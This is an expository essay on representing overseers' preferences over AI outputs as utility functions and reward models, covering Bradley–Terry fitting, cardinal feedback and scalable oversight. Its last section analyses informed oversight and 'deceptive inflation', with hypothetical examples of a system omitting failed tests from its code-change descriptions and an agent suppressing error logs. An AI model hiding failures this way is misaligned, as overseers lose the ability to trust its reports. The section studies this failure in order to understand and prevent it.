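# Representing human overseers' preferences over complex AI outputs as a utility function

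## The overseer's problem and what a utility function is

A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for the options a person prefers. Economists use utility functions to describe how people choose. People who train AI systems need something very similar. They collect human judgments of a system's outputs, turn those judgments into a score, and adjust the system until its outputs score higher. This method can fail if an output is too long or too technical for the person judging it, or if that person's judgments contradict one another, so that no single score agrees with all of them.

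### Two outputs of 2026

Bun is a program that runs, bundles and tests JavaScript code. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, moved it from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the work took one engineer 11 days, overseeing up to 64 instances of the AI model Claude at a time. The finished change added 1,009,272 lines. Reading them at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take 35 days.

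Sumner did not read all of the code. Two other Claude instances reviewed each new line, with instructions to assume that the code was wrong and find out how. Sumner checked that these reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and he read much of the code himself alongside the Zig. He also had a test suite that did not depend on the program's language and that, on Linux, ran about 60,000 tests with nearly 1.4 million individual checks. The port passed but still broke 19 things that had worked before, all since fixed. One of these bugs came from a line that both checked a condition and did some useful work. Rust removes checks of that type from the version that users receive, which also removed the work, while the developers' debug version ran correctly.

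Sumner works at Anthropic, which makes Claude, so he has a stake in the port's success. Some outside evidence suggests that the port works. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, searched his installed copy of Anthropic's Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust source files, a sign that the new Bun was already running on users' machines.

The other case is mathematical. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them a day later because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which two others relied, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By 10 October another 14 had needed repairs, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer called normal for work at the frontier in *On mass-produced math* (2026).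 About 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI conceded that some of the rest could contain issues, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to turn out correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

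Experts cannot always tell whether an output is good by reading it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it.

Lean helps a great deal by confirming that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind. Leech and colleagues noted that, as of 10 October, nobody had done so for these results. The two can differ. In September, for example, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, also with Lean code, and a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the code does not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen still thinks the code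 reflects a genuine solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

### Why training needs a number

An overseer is the person or team whose judgments of an AI system's outputs are used to train or select it. An output is anything the system produces for the overseer to judge, such as a report, a proof, a code change, or the record of a long task. Sumner was an overseer in the selecting sense when he decided to merge the port. To train a model to write better ports, he would have needed to turn his verdict into a reward, the number that training is designed to increase.

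In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output and receives a reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the system's parameters to make high-reward outputs more likely. In a game, the rules determine the reward, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. No such rule exists for a good report on tax law, so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge a sample of outputs, often by choosing the better of two. Developers fit a second model, called a reward model, to these judgments so that it can predict a score for any output, including the great majority that no person will see. They then train the original system using the predicted score as the reward.

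A plain ranking would not do for this, because the system does not have one fixed output for each task. It draws outputs at random, some more often than others, and every change of its parameters makes some of them likelier at the expense of the rest. The algorithm has to decide whether the trade is worth making. The usual target is the average reward,

J = Σ p(y) · r(y),

where p(y) is the probability that the system produces output y and r(y) is the reward for it. Averages require numbers, and it will turn out that they require numbers of a particular kind.

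### When a ranking has a utility function

An overseer's preference relation lists which output the overseer prefers in each pair they have a view on. The preferences are complete if, for every pair, the overseer either prefers one output or considers the two equally good. They are transitive if, whenever the overseer prefers A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C, and likewise when some of the comparisons are ties. A cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, violates transitivity.

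For a finite set of outputs, these two conditions guarantee that a utility function exists. One such function assigns each output the number of outputs ranked below it. Suppose an overseer ranks report A first, B and C tied next, and D last. D gets 0 because nothing ranks below it, B and C each get 1 because only D ranks below them, and A gets 3 because all three other reports rank below it.

The recipe works for any two outputs x and y. If the overseer prefers x, then by transitivity every output below y is also below x. Since y itself is below x too, the count for x is higher by at least one. If x and y are equally good, the same outputs lie below both, so the counts match.

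The reverse also holds. The ordering of numbers is complete and transitive, so preferences that lack either property have no utility function. A cycle would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible. If preferences are missing, scores fill them in, because any two scores either rank the outputs or tie them, even when the overseer has no view on how they compare. Slightly improving one of the outputs distinguishes a tie from a missing preference. If the two were tied, the overseer should now prefer the improved one. If the overseer still cannot choose, the preference was missing.

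Completeness and transitivity also suffice for an infinite set of outputs if the outputs can be listed one after another, as all finite texts can. One utility function gives the first text on the list a weight of 1/2, the next 1/4 and so on, and scores each text by the total weight of the texts ranked below it. The two conditions may not suffice when outputs vary continuously. For example, an overseer might grade systems on safety and speed, both measured on a continuous scale, and hold that any gain in safety, however tiny, outweighs any amount of speed. This ranking is complete and transitive, but a utility function for it would need a separate interval of numbers for each level of safety, to leave room for the differences in speed. Each interval would contain a fraction that is in none of the others. There are more levels of safety than fractions, so no utility function can represent this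 ranking.

The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that complete and transitive preferences over a space such as the plane of safety and speed have a continuous utility function if the preferences are also continuous. Continuity means that if the overseer prefers x to y, they also prefer anything close enough to x over anything close enough to y. The safety-first overseer's preferences are not continuous, because this overseer prefers the faster of two equally safe systems, but making the faster one even slightly less safe reverses that preference.

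### How much better: ordinal and cardinal utility

The counts in the recipe are an ordinal utility function. Only their order matters, so 3, 1, 1, 0 could be replaced by 900, 7, 7, −2. In a cardinal utility function, the sizes of the differences also matter, and average reward depends on them.

An overseer compares three code changes. A fixes a bug and tidies the surrounding code, B only fixes the bug, and C breaks users' programs. The overseer prefers A to B and B to C, so scoring each change by how many of the others it beats gives 2, 1 and 0. One version of the system produces A 70% of the time and C 30% of the time, while another always produces B. The first averages 1.4 and the second 1, so training on these scores would favour the first. Most overseers would probably object to that, but the ranking of A, B and C doesn't reflect their objection.

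In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern found a way to get the missing information. Their method has people rank lotteries as well as outcomes. A lottery is any set of outcomes with a probability for each, so a system that draws its outputs at random is a lottery. Their theorem, in its usual modern form, assumes four axioms.

- Completeness: the overseer ranks any two lotteries or holds them equally good. This excludes gaps, and there are many more places for gaps now that every mixture of outputs needs a verdict.
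- Transitivity: lottery L over M and M over N bring L over N. This excludes cycles.
- Continuity: if the overseer prefers L to M and M to N, then some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M. This excludes an overseer who would accept no chance at all, not even one in a trillion, of an output that wipes a customer's data.
- Independence: if the overseer prefers L to M, mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion does not change that. This excludes an overseer whose choice between L and M depends on what would have happened in the part that they share.

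People readily violate independence. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published an example in which many people prefer a certain million to a gamble with an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. When the shared 89% chance of a million is removed from both options, the choice is between an 11% chance of a million and a 10% chance of five million, and many of the same people switch to the chance of five million.

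If all four axioms hold, there is a utility function whose average ranks every lottery the way the overseer does. To find it, we set u(A) = 1 for the best output and u(C) = 0 for the worst, then ask the overseer at what probability p they would be indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery with chance p of A and 1 − p of C. Then u(B) = p. If p is 0.9, the steady system averages 0.9 and the reckless one 0.7, so the utility function ranks the steady system higher, as the overseer does.

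The function is unique up to scale and zero point, like temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Multiplying every value by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, does not change any ranking of lotteries. The ratios between differences also stay the same, so here the step from C to B is nine times the step from B to A on any scale.

### Where real overseers fall short

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, put the difficulty from the overseer's side. If his preferences came as a utility function that was easy to evaluate, he could use it as the reward and be done. Human preferences do not come like that. No judge, he argued, can hope to compare outcomes with global consistency. The most one can expect is that judgments are right when the case is obvious and a noisy stand-in for the truth when it is complicated, and writing down an actual number is harder again.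 (Among his remedies are a fixed yardstick for measuring how much better one action is than another, and a game in which two agents compete for the overseer's approval.)

An overseer may have a utility function but be unable to evaluate it, or may have inconsistent preferences, in which case there is no function to evaluate. The theorems concern whether the function exists. A mathematician who cares only whether a proof is correct has a utility function, which assigns 1 to a correct proof and 0 to a faulty one, but still cannot evaluate it for several hundred manuscripts.

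A single judgment can mislead for three reasons. First, the overseer may lack facts, like a reader who has not noticed the sign error. These include facts about the future because, as Christiano pointed out, an overseer who cares about long-term effects has to predict them as part of scoring. Second, the overseer may have no settled preference. A mathematician who knows everything about a correct proof that nobody can follow and a clear proof of a weaker result may be unable to say which is better, or may give different answers on different days. Third, the overseer may know the facts and have a settled view but make a slip, such as misreading a line, mixing up the two versions, or losing attention late in the day.

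Slips, missing facts and unsettled preferences can look the same in the data, since each can produce a label of A where the label should have been B or there should have been none, but they need different remedies. Slips tend to average out if one asks again or asks more people. Repetition doesn't help with missing facts, because everyone who overlooks the sign error gives the same wrong answer every time. Consistency is therefore weak evidence of good judgment. Overseers who always judged the longer proof to be better would satisfy completeness and transitivity, and the utility function fitted to their answers would measure length. When preferences are unsettled, there may be no right answer to recover, and an average over many answers could reflect little more than how someone phrased the question.

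Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge outputs they could not judge well unaided. These methods mainly aim to supply facts the overseer lacks. Sumner's hostile reviewers and the Lean proofs are both working examples, and both left problems for people to catch. But better facts alone will not make an overseer's preferences complete or free of cycles. Anyone who trains a system on human judgment therefore has to work out how to obtain good judgments of work the overseer cannot fully check, and whether one utility function can represent those judgments.

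## From pairwise judgments to a score

Before developers can fit a score to an overseer's judgments, they have to decide what to ask the overseer. Some questions reveal only which output the overseer prefers, while others also reveal how strongly.

### Ways of asking

| Format | Example | What the answer provides |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | How good is report A, from 1 to 5? | A level for one output, on a scale that people use differently |
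| Pairwise comparison | Which is better, A or B? | The order of two outputs |
| Ranking | Put A, B and C in order. | The order of every pair in the set |
| Strength of preference | Is A much better than B, slightly better, or about the same? | The order and a rough size |
| Gamble | Would you rather have B for certain, or a 90% chance of A and otherwise C? | The position of B between A and C |
| Willingness to pay | What is the most you would pay to get A instead of B? | The size of the difference in money |

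In *Lecture 8* of his course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Lambert describes several ways to collect preferences. Some scales for strength of preference have five points, with a tie in the middle. For its early Claude models, Anthropic used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so people had to prefer one answer. Many products collect only a thumbs up or down. According to Lambert, almost everyone in practice trains on pairwise comparisons. Developers reduce graded judgments to a winner and a loser and store any ratings separately.

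Ranking produces comparisons quickly, since an ordering of nine outputs contains 36 pairs. But the pairs are not independent judgments, because an overseer who misreads one output can get eight of them wrong at once.

### Why comparisons are easier than ratings

Christiano illustrates the argument for comparisons with the question of whether drinking a cup of coffee would be good for Alice. We could separately predict how happy she will be in a year if she drinks it and if she does not, then subtract. Both predictions would be very uncertain, so the difference would be almost entirely error. Comparing the two options directly is better because nearly everything else in Alice's life is the same in both.

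When two versions of a 40-page report differ in one paragraph, an overseer who rates them on different days may misjudge the shared pages by a different amount each time, and that difference could easily outweigh the effect of the paragraph. Comparing the versions side by side cancels this error, because the overseer misjudges the shared pages in the same way for both.

Christiano presented this as a hope. An error cancels only if it affects both outputs equally, so if one version is longer and the overseer overrates length, the error remains. Cancellation also hides flaws that both versions share. If both rely on a court ruling that a higher court has overturned, the overseer can pick the better version without learning that neither is usable.

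### The Bradley–Terry model

To get scores from comparisons, developers need an assumption about how the scores affect the overseer's answers. The usual one comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Each output i has a strength pᵢ, a positive number, and the chance that the overseer prefers i to j is

P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

The odds of preferring i to j are then pᵢ/pⱼ, so odds multiply along a chain. If the overseer favours A over B by 2 to 1 and B over C by 2 to 1, the model implies odds of 4 to 1 for A over C.

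Strengths have to be positive, but a neural network naturally produces numbers of either sign. Developers therefore write each strength as pᵢ = exp(rᵢ) and use r as the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(rᵢ) gives

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between the scores gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

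The same formula can also be derived from the overseer's errors. Suppose the overseer perceives the quality of each output with some random error and picks whichever looks better. If the difference between the two errors follows the bell-shaped logistic distribution, the probability of picking output i over output j is σ(rᵢ − rⱼ). The score gap therefore measures the difference in quality relative to the size of the overseer's errors.

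In *Lecture 2* of the same course, Lambert calls the model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature." Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of training methods, say the model fails when people's preferences form cycles or differ from person to person.

### The loss for training a reward model

For a single judgment, the model gives the overseer's actual answer a probability of σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). If the judgments are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms, and developers look for the scores that make it as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without changing which scores are best. Training algorithms minimise by convention, so developers also flip the sign. The loss for one judgment is then

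loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the preferred output 2 points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the rejected output scores 2 points higher. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap (preferred score minus rejected score) is σ(gap) − 1, which is close to −1 when the rejected output scores much higher and close to 0 when the preferred output does. Training therefore mostly corrects the scores of pairs that the reward model ranks differently from the overseer.

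The reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number at the end of the text. According to Lambert, developers typically train it on the data only once, because repeated passes would overfit it to those judgments.

The loss can also handle other types of answers. For a full ranking, the Plackett–Luce model assumes that the overseer picks the best output from the whole set, then the best of those remaining, and so on. With strengths of 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, the chance of the order A, B, C is 4/7 × 2/3, or about 38%. To account for strength of preference, Meta subtracted a margin from the gap when it trained Llama 2, so that strongly preferred outputs needed a larger lead to reach the same loss. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

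### Three reports and 900 judgments

Suppose developers have three reports, A, B and C, and collect 300 judgments on each pair. A beats B 200 to 100, B beats C 200 to 100, and A beats C 240 to 60.

For a pair with w wins in n judgments and a score gap of d, the total loss is

−w log σ(d) − (n − w) log(1 − σ(d)).

Its slope is nσ(d) − w, which is zero when σ(d) = w/n, so the best gap for the pair is the log-odds, log(w/(n − w)).

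| Pair | Judgments | Odds | Best gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 200 to 100 | 2 | 0.69 |
| B over C | 200 to 100 | 2 | 0.69 |
| A over C | 240 to 60 | 4 | 1.39 |

The two smaller gaps add up to the larger one, so scores of 1.39 for A, 0.69 for B and 0 for C fit all three pairs exactly. Scores of 101.39, 100.69 and 100 fit equally well, because adding a constant leaves the gaps unchanged. Doubling the scores, however, would raise the predicted chance that A beats B from 67% to 80%.

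This exact fit requires the odds to multiply correctly, which is a stronger condition than transitivity. Suppose A had beaten C only 200 to 100. The order would still be A, B, C, with no cycle, but no set of scores could reproduce all three results. The best-fitting scores would give A a 61% chance of beating B, B a 61% chance of beating C, and A a 72% chance of beating C.

### What a score gap measures

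A small advantage can produce a large score gap if nearly everyone notices it. Suppose report D is identical to A except that it corrects a misspelling of the client's name on the cover. If D beats A 297 to 3, the gap is log 99, or about 4.6, more than three times the gap between A and C.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) give a more troubling example in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. In one pair of responses, the worse response has an obvious spelling error that the better one doesn't. In another, the worse response gives dangerous medical advice and the better one gives accurate health information. People would choose the better response nearly 100% of the time in both pairs, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important.

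The standard gamble, the lottery question from the previous section, measures importance directly. If the overseer is indifferent between B for certain and a 90% chance of A with a 10% chance of C, B scores 0.9 on a scale where C is 0 and A is 1. The fitted scores put B at 0.69/1.39, or about 0.5, on the same scale. These numbers are compatible, because the comparisons show that the overseer finds B as hard to tell from A as from C, while the gamble shows that C would be a much worse result than B.

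Training on the fitted scores would therefore favour a reckless system like the one in the previous section. That system produces A 70% of the time and C otherwise, so its average score is 0.97, compared with 0.69 for a system that always produces B.

### Christiano's yardstick

Asking the overseer about gambles for every pair of outputs is awkward. Christiano suggested measuring every difference in a fixed unit, such as a dollar in the user's bank account. The overseer says how many dollars would make up for getting the worse action instead of the better one.

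A dollar is worth less to someone who already has many, so he also gave a more precise version using probabilities. The overseer says what chance of swapping the worse action for the better one is worth a dollar. If a 1% chance is worth a dollar, a guaranteed swap is worth 100 times as much as a dollar.

If the overseer has one known utility function, the choice of yardstick only changes the unit. But the choice matters if the system is unsure what the overseer values and has to average over several possibilities. If the overseer considered dollars almost worthless under one of them, every decision would be worth an enormous number of dollars there, and that possibility would dominate the average. Christiano therefore preferred a yardstick with a fairly stable value, such as a basket containing a minute of the user's time and 0.1% of a day's income.

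Measuring the size of preferences also shows how much the stakes vary. A user might pay one cent to change some decisions and $10,000 to change others. If the high-stakes decisions are rare, a training run may contain too few of them to learn from. Christiano proposes showing them to the system more often and scaling down their rewards to match, for example 100 times as often with a hundredth of the reward.

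### The case for cardinal feedback

Training that improves a language model's responses to one prompt can worsen its responses to another. Whitfill and Slocum argue that comparing responses within each prompt cannot settle such trade-offs. They prove that no training method given only rankings of responses can always find the model the overseer prefers.

The proof needs two models and two prompts. Suppose one model gives the better answer to a medical question and the other writes the better poem. Two overseers agree on which answer and which poem are better, but one cares more about medicine and the other more about poetry. They give identical answers to every comparison, so any method will choose the same model for both, and one overseer will get the model that is worse at what they care about more. Collecting more comparisons does not help, because they would agree on those too.

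The proof assumes that overseers always make the same choice when shown the same pair of responses. Real overseers sometimes change their choice, and the Bradley–Terry model uses how often they do so to estimate how much better one response is than the other. As the spelling example shows, this frequency reflects how noticeable a difference is, which may have little to do with its importance. Most datasets also contain only one comparison for each pair, so the reward model has to estimate the frequency from other pairs.

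To obtain sizes, Whitfill and Slocum asked five people for the most they would pay to get the better of two responses. For part of the data, they used a reference improvement worth 1 in place of money. They collected over 25,000 judgments and divided each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation to put them on a similar scale. According to the labelers, stating an amount added roughly 6–10% to the time per judgment. A reward model can learn from these amounts by minimising

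(r(better) − r(worse) − w)²,

where w is the stated amount. In their experiments they used a related method that trains the language model directly, without a separate reward model, and compared it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which does the same with plain comparisons.

In one experiment, people compared two models that differed on only three prompts, so they could say which model they preferred overall. Training on amounts selected a model they liked at least as much as the alternative in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO. Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded the one with promising results, so the advantage may be somewhat inflated.

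Another experiment used a reward model in place of a human overseer. Training on the exact differences between its scores led to 50% higher average reward than training only on which output scored higher. People's estimates of how much better one output is than another are much noisier than those exact differences.

With human data and ordinary training, the results on a language model with 7 billion parameters were modest. The model matched people's preferences in 51.6% of cases when trained on amounts and 51.1% when trained with DPO. When Whitfill and Slocum weighted each case by the stated amount, the figures were 56.7% and 52.8%. Training on amounts did better on differences of substance and worse on differences of style, as one would hope. But the unweighted results varied a great deal with one training setting, from 34% for both methods at one value to 65% against 50% at another.

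The payments were hypothetical, and the labelers agreed with one another only about 67% of the time on a small test set. The method also assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same to the person answering. An overseer who misses dangerous medical advice in an output will not offer to pay for its removal. Overall, the argument that rankings are not enough seems much stronger than the evidence that people can reliably judge how much better one output is than another.

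### Comparing stretches of behaviour

The overseer of a long task may compare two stretches of work rather than two finished outputs. Researchers usually assume that each step has a reward and that the overseer prefers the stretch with the higher total reward, called the partial return. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people instead judge how well the system acted given its situation.

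Their measure is regret, the amount of reward that a stretch of behaviour gives up compared with the best possible behaviour. If chance plays no part,

regret = V(start) − (rewards along the way + V(end)),

where V is the total reward that the best behaviour could still collect from that point. The chance of preferring one stretch to another is σ(regret of the other − regret of the one).

For example, suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. Walking two steps towards the goal and walking two steps away from it both have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The two steps towards the goal have a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, while the two steps away have a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model predicts that people prefer the steps towards the goal 98% of the time.

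Partial return can also get the order wrong. Knox and colleagues describe a car speeding towards a brick wall and another that escapes a crash with only a scrape. Only the car that escapes has lost any points so far, so the usual model ranks the one about to crash higher.

Adding a constant to the scores can also change the robot's best behaviour. It makes no difference when each output gets a single score, but if the robot gets 2 extra points per step, the penalty of 1 becomes a bonus of 1, and the best behaviour is never to reach the goal. Comparisons under the usual model cannot reveal this mistake, because the partial returns of two equally long stretches rise by the same amount. Comparisons that follow regret can reveal it, because the constant changes which steps are best.

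To test the two accounts, Knox and colleagues taught people a game in which a van makes deliveries on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and roads and obstacles had smaller costs. The participants then compared pairs of short drives. Removing people who had misunderstood the game left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. On answers held out for testing, the average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The regret model typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the answers people gave, and the partial return model about 54%.

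The researchers also used the answers to learn the game's rewards. With fewer than about 100 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the other model did, but with about 180 or more, both always did. The regret model therefore described people somewhat better in this small game, though neither model predicted individual answers well.

The accounts also differ in how they treat luck. Suppose a safe action earns nothing, while a risky one has equal chances of a loss of 10 and a win. The risk is worth taking if the win is worth 11 but not if it is worth 9. An overseer who compares outcomes ranks the win first, the safe result second and the loss last in both cases, so the answers do not show whether the risk is worthwhile. An overseer who compares decisions would favour the risky action at 11 and the safe one at 9, regardless of how the gamble turned out. The standard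 gamble elicits this same type of information.

For two complete reports answering the same request, the regret and partial return models make the same predictions, so the choice between them matters mainly for parts of long tasks and for tasks involving chance. The regret model also assumes that overseers can recognise good decisions, and Knox and colleagues expect this assumption to hold less well when people have less expertise. Someone supervising a technical task they barely understand may have little to judge by except visible results.

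### How many judgments it takes

Developers also use comparisons to check whether a new system is better than the old one, and small improvements are expensive to detect. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the standard approximation. If the new system's true win rate is 50% plus a margin δ, the required number of comparisons is

n ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² / (4δ²),

where z₁ and z₂ depend on how much risk of error the developers accept. At 5% significance, they accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, which gives z₁ = 1.96. At 80% power, they have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which gives z₂ = 0.84. To tell a 52% win rate from 50%, they need 2.80² / (4 × 0.02²), or about 4,900 comparisons. A 60% win rate needs only about 200, because the number falls with the square of the margin.

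These figures leave out ties. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two chatbots' answers, Lee found that ties typically made up 11% of the judgments for frequently compared pairs of models and 21% for the most evenly matched of those pairs. At 21%, developers would have to collect about 6,200 judgments to get 4,900 with a winner.

Lee also measured the margins in existing datasets. Of 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena with at least 200 decisive judgments, six (17.6%) had win rates between 40% and 60%. The same was true of 14.2% of comparisons in Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of generated images, and 41% of pairs of models in BigCodeArena, where people can run the code before judging it.

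These counts do not support Lee's conclusion that most comparisons have small margins. The median margin on Chatbot Arena was 0.32, which means the better model won 82% of the time. Lee attributes this to selection, since pairs with a clear winner tend to attract more judgments. The figures for images and code are also rough because they include comparisons with as few as ten decisive judgments. In about a third of samples of ten, a model that truly wins 70% of the time would win between 40% and 60%.

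Better prompts can reduce the number of judgments needed. Lee found that results varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Chatbot Arena, where users write their own prompts, as on MT-Bench, a fixed set of structured tasks. But a fixed set may not represent what users ask for.

Training a reward model does not require 4,900 judgments for every pair of outputs, because the model can learn from similar pairs. But confirming a small improvement on long, technical outputs with 4,900 comparisons would take one expert almost two and a half years of full-time work if each comparison takes an hour.

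Hiring more experts would shorten the wait, but it may not provide enough independent evidence. The formula assumes that errors in different judgments are independent. If the errors of any two judgments have a correlation of 0.001, perhaps because all the experts share a blind spot, then even an unlimited number of judgments provides no more evidence than 1,000 independent ones.

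## Judging an output one cannot see or understand in full

Repeating a judgment does not correct mistakes that come from missing information, and a system in training can learn to produce outputs that lead overseers to make those mistakes.

### The informed oversight problem

In *Informed oversight*, jessicat (2016) describes the problem using two agents. Agent A produces an output y. Overseer B gives A a reward B(y), which is B's estimate of the output's true utility U(y). A learns to produce outputs with a higher B(y).

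Raising B(y) amounts to raising U(y) if A cannot predict B's errors. Write the error as e(y) = B(y) − U(y). Given everything A knows,

expected B(y) = expected U(y) + expected e(y).

If B's expected error is zero for every output A could produce, the output with the highest expected reward also has the highest expected utility. Individual errors can be large, as long as A cannot predict which outputs they will affect. Overrating every output by the same amount is also harmless, because it doesn't change their ranking. But if B overrates some outputs more than others on average, A can get more reward by producing those. This can happen even if A has no concept of B's errors, because training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely regardless of why they were rewarded.

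The overseer B may fail the condition even if it is more intelligent than A, because A may know something about y that B cannot work out from y alone. Suppose A has to fill in part of a Sudoku grid, and the part is good only if it belongs to some complete solution. A solves the whole puzzle and gives B a few rows. B may be better at Sudoku than A, but most of the solutions B finds will not match A's rows, so B cannot tell whether the rows are good. In another of jessicat's examples, A has to produce pictures of cats that contain no hidden message. If B cannot detect such messages, it has to score the pictures the same whether or not they contain one.

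A commenter on Arbital's copy of the text, *Informed oversight*, noted a difference between these examples. A can prove that its Sudoku rows are good by showing the full solution, and B can easily reward A for doing so. For the picture, the only short proof would show that something is wrong, and A has no reason to provide it. Realistic outputs have arguments on both sides, so the overseer needs a way to draw out the unfavourable ones, which is the purpose of critiques and debate. B could also inspect how A arrived at y, but as jessicat pointed out, this requires B to understand something about A's internal workings.

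### Two code changes

Suppose an overseer compares two code changes by reading their descriptions.

| | Failed tests | True value | Judged value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change 1 | Left out of the description | 2 | 9 |
| Change 2 | Listed in the description | 6 | 6 |

If the overseer's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, they prefer Change 1 with probability σ(9 − 6), or 95%. If they knew about the failed tests, they would prefer it with probability σ(2 − 6), or 2%.

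More comparisons only narrow the confidence interval around a score gap that puts the outputs in the wrong order. The true gap is −4, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.1 to 3.9 after 100 judgments and from about 2.9 to 3.1 after 10,000.

A system that produces each change half the time has an average reward of 7.5 and an average true value of 4. If training makes it produce Change 1 every time, the reward rises to 9 and the true value falls to 2. The condition for informed oversight fails because the system controls the size of the error, which is 7 when the description leaves out the failures and 0 when it lists them.

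### What the overseer makes of the missing part

An overseer who suspected that a description without test results was hiding failures would have marked Change 1 down. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, build such guesses into the model of how people choose. Let s be everything that happened, G(s) its true value, and o the part the overseer sees. The overseer has a belief b(s | o), the probability that s happened given o, and values what they see at the average

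V(o) = Σ b(s | o) · G(s).

The chance that overseers prefer o to o′ is σ(β(V(o) − V(o′))), where a larger β means they pick the better-looking option more consistently.

Ordinary training treats the overseer's verdict on what they saw, o, as a verdict on everything that happened, s. Lang and colleagues show that with unlimited comparisons, and if the same events always look the same to the overseer, the system with the highest learned reward is the one whose behaviour looks best to the overseer. This also applies to methods such as DPO that train no separate reward model.

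The overseer can overestimate or underestimate any piece of behaviour. Lang and colleagues average these two errors separately and define two failures, here relative to a system that is truly the best:

- Deceptive inflation: the system looks better than the best one, and the overseer overestimates it more.
- Overjustification: the system is worse than the best one, and the overseer underestimates it less.

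Choosing Change 1 over Change 2 is deceptive inflation. Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and leave the rest for planning. Spending the whole hour on the explanation gives the adviser a more accurate picture, but wastes time needed for planning. The definitions of deceptive inflation and overjustification don't require the system to intend anything.

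Their main theorem is that at least one of the failures must occur whenever training on appearances picks a system that is not truly the best, provided the truly best system does not also look best. A system's average apparent value minus its average true value equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. The system that training picks looks better than the truly best system but is worse, so this difference is larger for it, which means it has more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

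An overseer's suspicion can stop an agent from hiding its failures, but it can also lead the agent to prove its successes in ways the overseer dislikes. In one example, an agent installs software and the overseer reads only the log. The agent can suppress error messages, so when the log does not mention a package, the overseer has to guess whether the agent skipped it or hid a failed attempt. If the overseer is too trusting, the agent benefits from hiding the failure. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message by default, but the agent can turn on a long log that the overseer would rather not read. An overseer who is too suspicious gives the agent a reason to turn it on.

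How suspicious an overseer should be depends on how the system behaves. If the overseer knew exactly how it behaves and reasoned perfectly, outputs would on average be as good as they looked. But training keeps changing the system's behavior, so a well-calibrated overseer may not stay that way.

### Using the overseer's beliefs to interpret the feedback

Developers who know what an overseer believed the AI did can treat the overseer's verdict as a judgment of that behaviour, even if the AI did something else. In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball, and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of it. If developers knew that these people believed the hand had grasped the ball, they could conclude that the people wanted it grasped, and reward grasping.

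Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give a general model of feedback from overseers who cannot see or understand an output in full. They consider it unrealistic that people hold probabilities over everything that might have happened, so they describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a proof is correct. An output's true value is the sum of the amounts of each feature it has, weighted by how much the overseer cares about each feature. The overseer's feedback is the same weighted sum, but uses the amounts the overseer believes the output has. The model also covers overseers who see everything but cannot understand it, such as a mathematician who has a complete proof and wrongly believes it is correct.

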